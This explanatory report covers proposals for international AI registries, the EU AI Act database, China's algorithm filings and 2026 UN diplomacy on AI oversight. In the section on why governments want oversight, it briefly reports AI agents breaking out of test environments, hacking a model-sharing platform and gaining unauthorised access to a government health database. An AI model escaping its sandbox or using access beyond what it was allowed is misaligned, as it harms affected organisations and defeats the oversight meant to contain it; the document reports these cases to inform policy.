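# International AI registries: why they win political support and why they take long to negotiate

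## What is an international AI registry, and does one exist?

An AI registry is an official list of AI models, AI systems, training runs, chips or incidents. Much as with a company or medicines register, whoever is responsible for a listed item files a standard set of facts about it with an authority. An international registry takes entries from several states under rules those states have agreed on. No worldwide AI registry exists as of December 2026. The European Union has passed a law creating a registry for its 27 member states, but that registry has not opened. China has a national filing system, and a few cities list the algorithms their own offices use.

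AI registries can differ greatly depending on what they list. A model is the trained software itself, such as the language model behind a chatbot. A system is a product built around a model, such as a tool for sorting job applications or grading exams. A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on EU AI law explain. Many systems can use the same model, so a list of the most capable models might have dozens of entries while a list of systems had thousands. A register of training runs would record the large computations that produce new models, possibly before the models exist. A register of chips or data centres would record the hardware used for those runs, and a register of incidents would record harm after it occurred.

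Registries also differ in who keeps them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) traces the first significant one to New York City, where a 2019 mayoral order covered algorithmic tools that help city agencies make decisions with a material effect on the public. Amsterdam and Helsinki have similar lists. At first, the New York entries gave only the agency and the tool's name, purpose, function and date of first use. The registrants were the city's own offices, which a mayor can instruct to register, whereas a national registry has to cover private companies and an international one has to cover private companies in other countries.

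### Registries, licences, inspections and incident reports

A registry by itself only gives an authority information. A licensing system also lets the authority decide who may carry out an activity, as with doctors, who need approval before they can practise medicine.

Under an inspection regime, officials go and check for themselves. EU law now provides for this for some AI systems, under amendments in force since 27 July 2026 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Officials of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor, may enter a company's premises, copy its records and data, question its staff, and seal rooms and files for as long as the inspection needs. Under an incident-reporting scheme, the duty to file begins only when something has gone wrong. The EU's duty to report serious incidents will apply to the main group of high-risk systems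 from 2 December 2027, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank.

The tools depend on each other more than their definitions suggest. Inspectors need to know whom to visit, and an incident report is more useful when an authority can match it to a known model. The US Food and Drug Administration, which McKernon and colleagues use as a comparison, has one system for registering medical devices and another for reports of devices that failed or hurt someone. A registry also needs verification, meaning checks by someone other than the registrant, because otherwise it contains only companies' statements about themselves.

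### The 2024 proposal for national registries

McKernon, Glasser, Deric Cheng and Gillian Hadfield published their design in September 2024. They wanted each national government to run a central database of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. They argued that governments had less insight into AI than into food, drugs or chemicals, and relied on what developers chose to share. A registry would let officials track what the leading models can do, identify which models a given rule applies to, and build their own technical staff.

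Before releasing a qualifying model to the public, its developer would file the following:

- the company's legal identity and contact details;
- the model's size in parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and a high-level description of its architecture;
- the computing power spent on training, and the hardware in general terms;
- the amount, type and origin of the training data;
- which parts of the model, if any, are open to the public;
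- the security measures that protect it;
- what the model is for, and any major alternative uses that turned up during development;
- the methods and results of any safety or capability tests that the developer ran;
- how the developer monitors the model after release.

The item on tests covers only those that developers have already done, so a developer that tested little would have little to report. McKernon and colleagues chose this limit because they thought the science of AI evaluation was too immature to justify compulsory tests.

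They used stand-ins for capability to decide which models qualify. A model would go on the register if its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of "compute") or at least 10^14 tokens of data (a token is a word or a piece of one), or if it used at least 10^12 parameters at a time while running. They set these thresholds just above the level of every model released before January 2024, so that the next generation would have to register but existing models would not. A far lower compute threshold, 10^23 operations, would apply to models that specialise in dangerous fields such as biological or nuclear weapons, or that have been shown to make such work easier. They knew the criteria would need regular revision, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute.

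Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. Closely related models could share one entry as a "model family", but a version that outgrew its predecessors by some margin would need a full new filing. The suggested margin is 20% in size, compute or data. Almost all of the registry would be visible only to approved officials. Members of the public could check only whether a given model was registered.

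McKernon and colleagues chose to have models registered at public release, and not earlier, because the information would be more accurate by then and the burden lighter. They accept one drawback, which is that a model could do harm before release, for instance if someone stole it or its developer lost control of it during testing. They hoped that governments would later look into development itself. Another drawback is that a model a company uses only internally would never appear in the registry.

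Enforcement, the most distinctive part of the design, would rely mainly on customers. Any business that used a frontier model would have to check that the developer had registered it, much as a bank must check who its customers are, or face a fine. Each registered model would have an identifier and a digital certificate to make the check quick. An unregistered model would therefore lose its market, and the government would need fewer auditors. The paper predicts that this would work best between businesses, where a phone maker or a search company has a great deal to lose, and says there is little point in prosecuting individual chatbot users.

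Fines on developers come second. McKernon and colleagues wanted them tied mainly to annual turnover, because a fixed sum that would ruin an academic team would be trivial for a large laboratory. They set no percentage but pointed to EU data-protection law, under which fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

This makes registration a condition of doing business, much like a licence, except that the authority cannot reject a model as unsafe. The proposal excludes licensing and compulsory safety standards, so a developer meets its legal obligation by filing a complete and truthful entry.

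McKernon and colleagues favor a national registry because it needs regulators and courts that can fine a company and keep its product off the market, and they doubt that any government below the national level could supply them. That reasoning doesn't rule out an international registry, an option they address in one sentence. "International organizations have wider scope and greater political support," they write, "but also necessarily involve negotiation between many more stakeholders."

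The sentence has no footnote, though the paper has more than 340, and the paper cites no evidence for either half of the claim. It does not specify whose support an international registry would win, or whether a government that supports one in principle would also require its own companies to file. Nor does it estimate how much time the extra parties would add. The paper is open to international coordination. It calls for national registries to follow common standards and raises the possibility that countries might eventually adopt a single registry. But it favors starting at the national level mainly because of this trade-off, which can be tested against the record of AI diplomacy and of registers in other fields.

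### What exists at the end of 2026

The nearest thing to an international AI registry is the EU database for high-risk AI systems, established under Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. "High-risk" refers to how a system is used, not how powerful it is. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas, including education, law enforcement, migration and the management of workers. A company must register such a system before selling it or putting it into service, and a public authority that uses one must register that use. Private users have no such duty, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database.

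Most entries will be public, the opposite of what McKernon and colleagues wanted. But only certain authorities will see entries in security-related areas, and systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, will go into national databases instead. The civil-liberties group Statewatch has reprinted the required fields in *Annex II*, which marks the items that entries for police, migration, asylum and border-control systems may omit.

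The database also includes systems from companies outside Europe. The law firm Cooley notes, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. An American or Chinese provider of hiring software would have to file to serve European customers, but the database would not include systems that nobody offers or uses in Europe.

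The European Commission's register is not yet open for filings. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported for the news outlet Euractiv in July that the Commission would set it up only in the second half of 2027. A prototype is online under the title *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, labelled "POC", for proof of concept. In August 2026 it listed 18 providers, at least some of which were plainly test data.

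The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone Article 49, which contains the duty to register, so Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, and the database does not yet exist, so in practice very little registration can happen before December 2027. The Commission's own guidance lists registration among the obligations on high-risk systems and gives December 2027 as the start for Annex III.

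The Omnibus also trimmed what some companies must file. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a provider whose system falls within a sensitive area can avoid the high-risk rules if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. The provider must still register the system, so that others can see who has claimed the exemption. The Commission proposed dropping that requirement. According to *A view from Brussels*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil-society groups and some legislators warned of a loophole.

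The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the requirement to register AI systems that their providers consider not to be high-risk, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it removes two fields from the form: the short summary of the provider's reasons, and the list of member states where the system is available. The public will still see which legal condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

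The EU timetable shows that a registry can take years to set up even in favourable conditions. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and the Council adopted it in May 2024. If the database opens in late 2027, more than six years will have passed since the proposal, more than half of them after governments agreed on the text. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to the high-risk rules as a whole to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and do not mention disagreement between states. The EU also began with advantages that no worldwide registry would have, since its members already share a parliament, a court and a treaty that lets them pass binding law by an ordinary procedure.

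Frontier models come under a separate EU rule. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the figure that McKernon and colleagues proposed. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition, or after it becomes clear that the model will meet it. The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk.

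This comes much closer to a frontier-model registry than the database does, because it covers models regardless of their use and can apply before release. The obligations on general-purpose models began in August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. The Commission started to enforce the Act in August 2026, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Changing the compute threshold is quick by international standards, because the Commission can do it by itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for longer.

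The United States briefly had something similar. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. McKernon and colleagues noted in 2024 that no existing model had reached the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted later that year, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers must publish safety documents and report serious incidents, but it creates no register of models.

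China's filing system is older than any of these. It began with rules on recommendation algorithms that the government issued in 2021 and extended in 2022 and 2023. As McKernon and colleagues described it in 2024, a provider must file if its algorithm generates synthetic content, or if it has what the rules call "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The filing includes the provider's name, the field of application and a self-assessment report, and is due within ten days of publication. The system's main purpose is to manage AI's effect on public opinion and prevent social disruption. The 2023 measures on generative AI also require a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion. Where officials can delay a service because of that assessment, the filing works as a licence in practice.

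Merging these lists would not produce a world registry, because each uses a different criterion. The EU database records sensitive uses, the EU notification rule is based on the scale of training, and the Chinese system is based on influence over the public. A single chatbot model might fall under all three or only one. Governments that wanted a common registry would first have to agree on what it should list, and the 2026 calls for international oversight of AI have not yet led to such an agreement.

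### The forms an agreement could take

An agreement of this kind could take several forms. A political declaration is a public text that states sign without taking on a legal duty. A General Assembly resolution is a decision of the UN's 193 members. It can create a UN body or register but seldom binds states in law. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, usually through ratification, the act by which a state that has signed the treaty accepts it as law. A treaty can also create a treaty-based body, an organisation with its own powers and duties, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps accounts of nuclear material.

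Negotiations also differ in who takes part. In a multilateral negotiation, three or more states negotiate and only states decide. In a multi-stakeholder negotiation, companies, researchers and civil society join them, with or without a vote. The "many more stakeholders" in the 2024 proposal could mean more states or more of these other groups. The difference affects how long a treaty takes, because each additional state may have to ratify it, while companies have no role in ratification.

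## Why do governments support international oversight and registration of AI?

In 2024, McKernon and colleagues credited international organisations with "greater political support" but did not say whose. By November 2026, 32 states had signed a call for tighter control of frontier AI that raises the idea of a new international institution. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a worldwide framework within a year, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Security Council that they wanted common standards. But nearly all of this support is for testing, shared standards and reports of serious incidents. None of the main proposals included a registry of models, and the United States, home to many of the leading developers, opposes anything it regards as global governance.

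### What governments hope to gain

The simplest argument is that AI's risks cross borders, but most laws apply only within one country. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that models may come from a couple of places but "the risk can travel anywhere", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recounts two recent cases. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. In the Australian case, the developer and the database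 were in different countries.

A registry would help only modestly in such a case. Australian officials with access to the entry could have learned which model they were dealing with, what tests its developer had run and whom to call, but the registry would not have stopped the agent.

That access matters most to states with no leading laboratory. The European Union can make filing a condition of selling to its large market, but Barbados can't expect a developer in California to file information just for Barbados. Many governments also lack the staff to use such information. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. An international registry would let small states share the bargaining power of large ones, and perhaps some of their analysis.

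These states also want a say in the rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained in November that small countries are seldom consulted on rules they will have to live with, as allAfrica (2026) reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said on the same occasion that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue, the UN's new forum on AI governance, had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. When asked, Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and added that the right to stop using a product had to be a condition of buying it. A registry would not give her that power, but she would need to know which models were in use in Barbados before she could switch one off.

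Governments also fear being undercut. Suppose one country makes its developers test every model for three months before release and its neighbour does not. The first country's companies lose customers and may move, so its government has a reason to weaken the rule, and the neighbour has no reason to adopt it. If both countries commit to the rule, neither puts its own companies at a disadvantage to the other's. Guterres had this in mind when he warned on 16 September that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (AsiaOne, *UN chief urges global AI co-operation*, 2026). Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made the same point more positively when he told the General Assembly that rules give countries the assurance to move faster.

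This argument is stronger for testing rules than for registration. Filling in a form twice a year costs a large developer very little, so a country that requires it alone hardly puts its companies at a disadvantage. But a registry can help states check on each other. A government that has agreed to compulsory testing will want some evidence that its rivals' developers are testing too, and a shared list of models and their test results would provide part of it.

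A registry should also require a state to give up less sovereignty than the alternatives. An inspection regime lets foreign officials into a company's premises, and a ban stops the company's work. With a registry, each government could collect filings from its own companies under its own law and share an agreed set of facts. This argument is inferred from how registries work; the leaders who spoke in 2026 did not make it. However, the form that McKernon and colleagues designed covers security measures and test results, and a government that regards its AI companies as strategic assets may not want a rival to read these.

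### Who takes part, and whether it works

Several of these motives concern the right to make rules, which political scientists call legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf's book on the European Union, *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguishes two sources of it. A body has input legitimacy to the extent that the people who live under its decisions have a say in them, and output legitimacy to the extent that those decisions solve their problems. For example, a village meeting that everyone attends but that never gets the road repaired has input legitimacy but lacks output legitimacy.

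Later writers disagree about whether legitimacy is an empirical or a normative question. Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn (2019), in *The Legitimacy and Legitimation of International Organizations*, treat it as the belief among an organisation's audiences that it exercises its authority appropriately. Researchers can measure this belief with surveys, and governments can try to strengthen or weaken it with speeches. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), ask instead whether a body deserves such belief. They argue that debates about AI governance focus on outcomes and neglect procedure, that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and that much of the global governance of AI falls short of it. By their standard, giving every state a vote would probably not be enough, because many governments do not answer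 to their own people.

Guterres appealed to input legitimacy at the Bridgetown summit in November when he insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. In the same conversation, he conceded that power was moving from states to a few companies and individuals, and that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were "today not adequately equipped" for that. A worldwide AI registry could easily end up in the same position. If it had 190 members but no entries from American developers, it would have a strong claim to represent the world but very little information to offer.

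In a survey experiment by Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019), *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*, both fair and open procedures and good performance raised people's confidence in international bodies. The researchers gave people in four countries varying descriptions of these bodies and asked how much confidence they had in each. The bodies dealt with economic, security and climate policy, not AI, so the result carries over only if people judge an AI agency roughly as they judge a climate one. If they do, a government could not rely on either open participation or efficiency in a registry to make up for the lack of the other.

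### The record of September and November 2026

AI received far more attention at the UN in 2026 than in any earlier year for which figures are available. Speakers raised it in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Debate, the series of national speeches that opens each session of the General Assembly. The Center on International Cooperation notes that only five delegations had done so four years earlier. In November, Gill gave a higher figure of 135 leaders, compared with three in 2017. The two figures probably differ because the 128 covers only speeches in the General Debate, while Gill was referring to the whole "high-level week", which also includes summits and side meetings. Neither source explains the difference.

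Both figures measure attention, so which one is right makes little difference to the argument. A speech against global governance of AI counts as one mention, just like a speech in favour of it, so signatures are better evidence of support.

#### The Call for Control

The most widely signed statement is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September. This political declaration opens with the benefits of AI, then mentions AI systems that have recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and makes three requests.

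- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and should see to it that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
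- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish-language announcement by the President of the Republic of Finland, reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries signed at launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Besides the Nordic and Baltic countries, the signatories included Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. By 20 November, the list had grown to 32 states and the Commission.

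That group is broad by region and type of government, but it began without the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India, none of which had signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Not all of these governments were opposed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency, and France was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the subject.

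#### The Security Council, 23 September

In September, France used its rotating presidency of the Council to convene ministers on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which would bring AI within the Council's remit of peace and security.

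Four speakers from outside government who work on AI all asked for some form of incident reporting. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarises their requests. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, along with common tests and ways for states to verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which had been the victim in July, wanted firms to be required to share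 the full record of what their agents do.

Bengio went furthest by also calling for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

The governments disagreed more than the guests did. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Xinhua's report in Chinese, gives the main positions. The French foreign minister urged states to make rules together under the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global governance mechanism. The British foreign minister wanted governments to secure transparency from AI companies and get better at preventing accidents. A Russian deputy ambassador said that each state should decide at the national level how to keep AI under human control, and that any international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. The American and Chinese speakers disagreed with each other and, in part, with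 the French hosts.

#### Singapore's framework convention

Three days later, Balakrishnan told the General Debate that states should look at every option, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) compares this to the UN's convention on climate change. A framework convention is a treaty that sets broad principles and creates institutions, but leaves detailed duties to later agreements. Those agreements could add a registry or a testing regime.

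Balakrishnan also thought that AI might need an institution to do some of what the International Telecommunication Union does for telecoms and the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. He thought it was too late for a halt because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Instead, he spoke of shared rules, like traffic rules that drivers understand the same way in New York, Beijing, Moscow or Singapore. He added that a lasting approach must give every state a meaningful stake, even those without the most advanced models.

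The headline is somewhat stronger than Singapore's speech, since to "explore all options" is much less than to propose a draft. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made a similar appeal for a common international legal framework in his own address, but neither speech set out terms to negotiate. Garekar also describes the Call for Control as demanding "binding" international oversight, but the Call does not use that word, and its signatories asked states only to explore a new institution.

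#### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to 谭's Xinhua report, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), citing AFP, reports that Guterres used the summit to give states a year to draw up a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI's risks, with credible independent oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot yet do these things. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from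 each other's, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

A year is very short for a worldwide agreement, and Guterres will not see it through because he leaves office at the end of December 2026. As of the summit, the UN had not chosen his successor. Speaking to reporters at the close, he described the joint call from Bridgetown more cautiously, as a call to "begin discussions" on a framework. Gill had already lowered expectations of its legal force, saying "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and presented it as something countries could use to build up their national arrangements. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and kept military AI off the agenda.

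The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic amount of computing power. Many of the governments that back international cooperation on AI want access to the technology at least as much as they want to restrain it, and an agreement that offered them only a registry would probably lose some of their support.

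### The American, Chinese and Russian positions

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and said the fast progress of frontier AI was no reason to pause. That same month, President Trump had obtained a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety from technology executives. AFP judged that American regulators were unlikely to intervene and called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream".

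There is a reasonable case for the American position. The US government can already reach most of the leading developers through its own law, so a worldwide registry would teach it little about them, while other governments, China's among them, would learn a good deal. It might learn something about Chinese models in return, but only if it trusted the Chinese entries. There is also a more general argument for keeping rules close to home. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, favours a role for the UN, yet she too holds that countries should deal with AI nationally wherever they can and leave to the UN the problems that spill across borders. She is one of several specialists interviewed by Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

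The United States objects to governance but not to every UN text on AI. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's mission at the UN, reminded Stokel-Walker that the United States introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on AI and that China followed with one of its own. Oweke still thinks any UN role beyond hosting frank discussions depends on persuading Washington, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

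China says it wants international governance of AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel, that developing countries should have more representation and a stronger voice, and that states should soon agree on a global framework with broad consensus (东南网, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*, 2026, republishing Xinhua's report). Fu had promised in the summer to work through the UN on the major questions of AI governance (China Daily, 2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) centres on the contrast between China's position and Washington's.

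China's support is conditional, however. Fu criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to pick a side, and he defended every state's right to choose its own AI products and suppliers. Both remarks are presumably aimed at American efforts to keep advanced technology from China and to steer other countries away from Chinese products. He also praised the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated and which is based in Shanghai, as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and invited more countries to join. China might therefore resist a registry that a group of mostly Western states designed and then opened to others, even if it liked the contents. China already requires its own companies to file details of their algorithms with the state, so the idea of a compulsory list is familiar there, but Fu did not indicate whether Beijing would share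 those filings with anyone.

Russia's position could, in principle, be compatible with a registry. If each state decides on its own controls, it could also keep its own list and exchange parts of it. But Russia's insistence on consensus would give every participant a veto over what was exchanged.

### Support for a registry in particular

The evidence so far concerns oversight in general. Comparing the 2026 proposals with the specific idea of registration gives a different picture. The table's entries for speeches and for Guterres's framework are based on press reports.

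| Proposal | Registration of models | Shared incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Not mentioned | Yes, for serious safety incidents |
| Bengio, Security Council | Not mentioned, but asked for licensing | Yes, with a common definition |
| Altman, Security Council | Not mentioned | Yes, with a classification |
| Amodei, Security Council | Not mentioned | Yes, for incidents significant to global security |
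| Delangue, Security Council | Not mentioned | Yes, with standards for disclosure |
| Singapore, General Debate, 26 September | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Guterres's framework, 23 November | Not mentioned; "basic transparency requirements" | Openness about serious incidents and near misses |

A register of incidents is also an AI registry in the broad sense, and it has political support. Schüür names incident monitoring as an area where international action might be achievable, since otherwise every country would have to build its own system. Even the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in September. Such a register probably appeals to governments because most companies would file nothing in most years, and other states would get warnings they can act on. With a register of models, every leading developer would be asked to hand over information about its main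 product, even if that product has never caused trouble.

Some of the proposals would nevertheless be hard to carry out without a list of models. The Call for Control proposes an institution that can convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold, which would first have to know that the model exists and how it performed in tests. Amodei's proposal that states verify each other's commitments raises the same difficulty. Governments may therefore find that they need a registry once they start work on these proposals. This is a guess, though, and not evidence that they want one now.

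A less flattering explanation for the broad support is that the texts require little of governments. Signing the Call creates no legal obligations. Eight of the first twenty countries on the list belong to the EU, whose AI Act already includes registration and a duty to report serious incidents, so much of what the Call proposes was EU policy before they signed. For Kenya, Moldova or Bahrain, compulsory testing of frontier models would apply almost entirely to foreign companies. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, can slow AI development.

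The support has substance. Heads of government endorsed mandatory testing of frontier models before release, which the United States, the industry's largest host, does not require, and a dozen more states joined them within two months. Some of these countries, such as Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates, have AI developers that such a rule would affect. But McKernon and colleagues' 2024 claim holds best for governments that would mainly receive information from an international registry. Among those that would have to supply most of it, the United States is opposed, and China has endorsed a UN framework without saying what its companies would disclose.

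## What has to be agreed, and why do more parties make it slower?

A government can back an AI registry in principle long before it has worked out what its own companies would file. To open one, members would have to agree on what goes on it, what each entry contains, who may read the entries, who files them, who hosts and pays for the registry, what happens when an entry is false or missing, whether military systems are exempt, and how the rules can change later. Governments have never negotiated over a worldwide registry of models, so most descriptions of the positions they would take are guesses based on their interests and on what they have said about AI oversight in general.

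### What goes on the register and who may read it

A registry needs a test for whether a developer has to file. McKernon and colleagues used compute, data and size as stand-ins for capability. Developers would probably also favor a compute threshold, since they can calculate the figure themselves and a high threshold covers few models. But the EU, California and China have already picked different tests, and each would probably prefer that the others change. Civil-society groups often care more about how people use a system, because even a small program can do harm, for example by wrongly cutting off someone's benefits.

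The lower threshold for dangerous specialities raises a similar problem. McKernon and colleagues list nuclear, chemical and biological work, cyberattacks, and models that can copy or improve themselves, and they suggest that each government adapt the list to its own security concerns. One government can do that easily, but in a worldwide negotiation many states would have items to add, and China could ask to include models that can mobilise public opinion.

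States without laboratories want the register to include every foreign model their citizens use, but they may not want it to include their own work. The UN's scientific panel on AI advised countries in November 2026 that they can adapt open models to local needs, using rented computing power and their own data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). A health ministry that followed this advice would not want to fill in a long form for its adapted copy. Versions also multiply quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3 family grew from eight models in 2020 to at least fifty by 2024. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer file one entry for such a family, but an international agreement would also have to say who files when a university in one country modifies an open model from another.

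McKernon and colleagues argue that a registry entry should contain the minimum information. They also give a longer list of facts that a registry could request but might not need, such as revenue from the model, the share of the company in foreign ownership, and major customers and government contracts. Every item on that list would appeal to some ministry. A state with no AI developers can ask for an extra field without burdening its own companies, so a large membership will tend to produce a long form unless the states that host developers resist.

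Secrecy is harder to arrange internationally than nationally. McKernon and colleagues wanted a closed registry partly because it would be quicker to set up, with less public scrutiny, fewer legal conflicts and less resistance from AI companies. But in their design, the entries are read by officials of the developer's own government. In an international registry, officials of a rival government could read them too, and a state that could read nothing would have little reason to join.

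Existing registers offer some compromises. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) restricts most of its nuclear material database to authorised staff and member states. REACH, the EU's chemicals register, publishes how a substance is classified and labelled but keeps its full composition and manufacturing process confidential. An AI registry could similarly publish a model's name and purpose, show test summaries to all member governments, and leave the most sensitive details with the developer's home state. Civil-society groups would probably object that the public part contained too little to be useful.

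### Who files, who hosts and who enforces

Chemical suppliers register directly with an EU agency, and AI developers could do the same with an international one. A company that sells in fifty countries would save a lot of work by filing once. McKernon and colleagues also suggest mutual recognition, under which one country accepts a registration made in another. A leading AI state, however, would probably insist that entries pass through its own authorities so it could remove anything that touched on national security. Other governments and civil-society groups would then suspect it of protecting its companies.

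The choice of host affects who will take part. China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and has its own organisation in Shanghai, while the United States objects to global governance altogether. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, first proposed a new intergovernmental body for AI but came to accept that an existing one might do, such as the OECD or UNESCO. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, and China is not one of them. McKernon and colleagues wanted governments to run their registries themselves, and they cite Boeing, whose failures investigators linked to shortcomings in a system that let the company certify some of its own work. Governments can't all run a shared registry themselves, so most would have to trust staff they did not appoint.

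States also disagree about how to fund a registry. If they paid in proportion to the size of their economies, the United States and China would pay the most, even though they need the registry least. If developers paid fees, the registry would depend financially on the companies it was meant to monitor.

Enforcement is difficult because an international registry would have no courts of its own. National authorities can impose very large penalties. In 2009, American authorities fined the drug company Pfizer $2.3 billion, about 4.6% of its annual turnover, for promoting drugs for unapproved uses. A leading AI state would want to keep that power over its own developers. States without AI laboratories would want some remedy when the leading state failed to penalize a developer, such as the right to tell their own businesses to stop using that developer's model.

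Under a definition that Erdélyi and Goldsmith borrow, hard law binds states, sets out precise duties, and gives a third party the power to interpret and enforce them. An agreement can be strong in some of these respects and weak in others. For example, a registry treaty could oblige states to collect an exact list of facts but leave each state to punish its own companies. Leading AI states would probably find that easier to sign than a treaty with a tribunal.

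### Military systems and later changes

States with advanced armed forces will almost certainly want to exempt military AI. The EU's AI Act already exempts systems used only for military or defence purposes. But an army may use the same model as a bank. A government could then ask to exempt only the military version, or claim that the whole model was too sensitive to register. The broader the exemption, the easier it is for a developer with defence contracts to keep its best models off the registry. Civil-society groups and states without AI laboratories therefore have good reason to want a narrow exemption.

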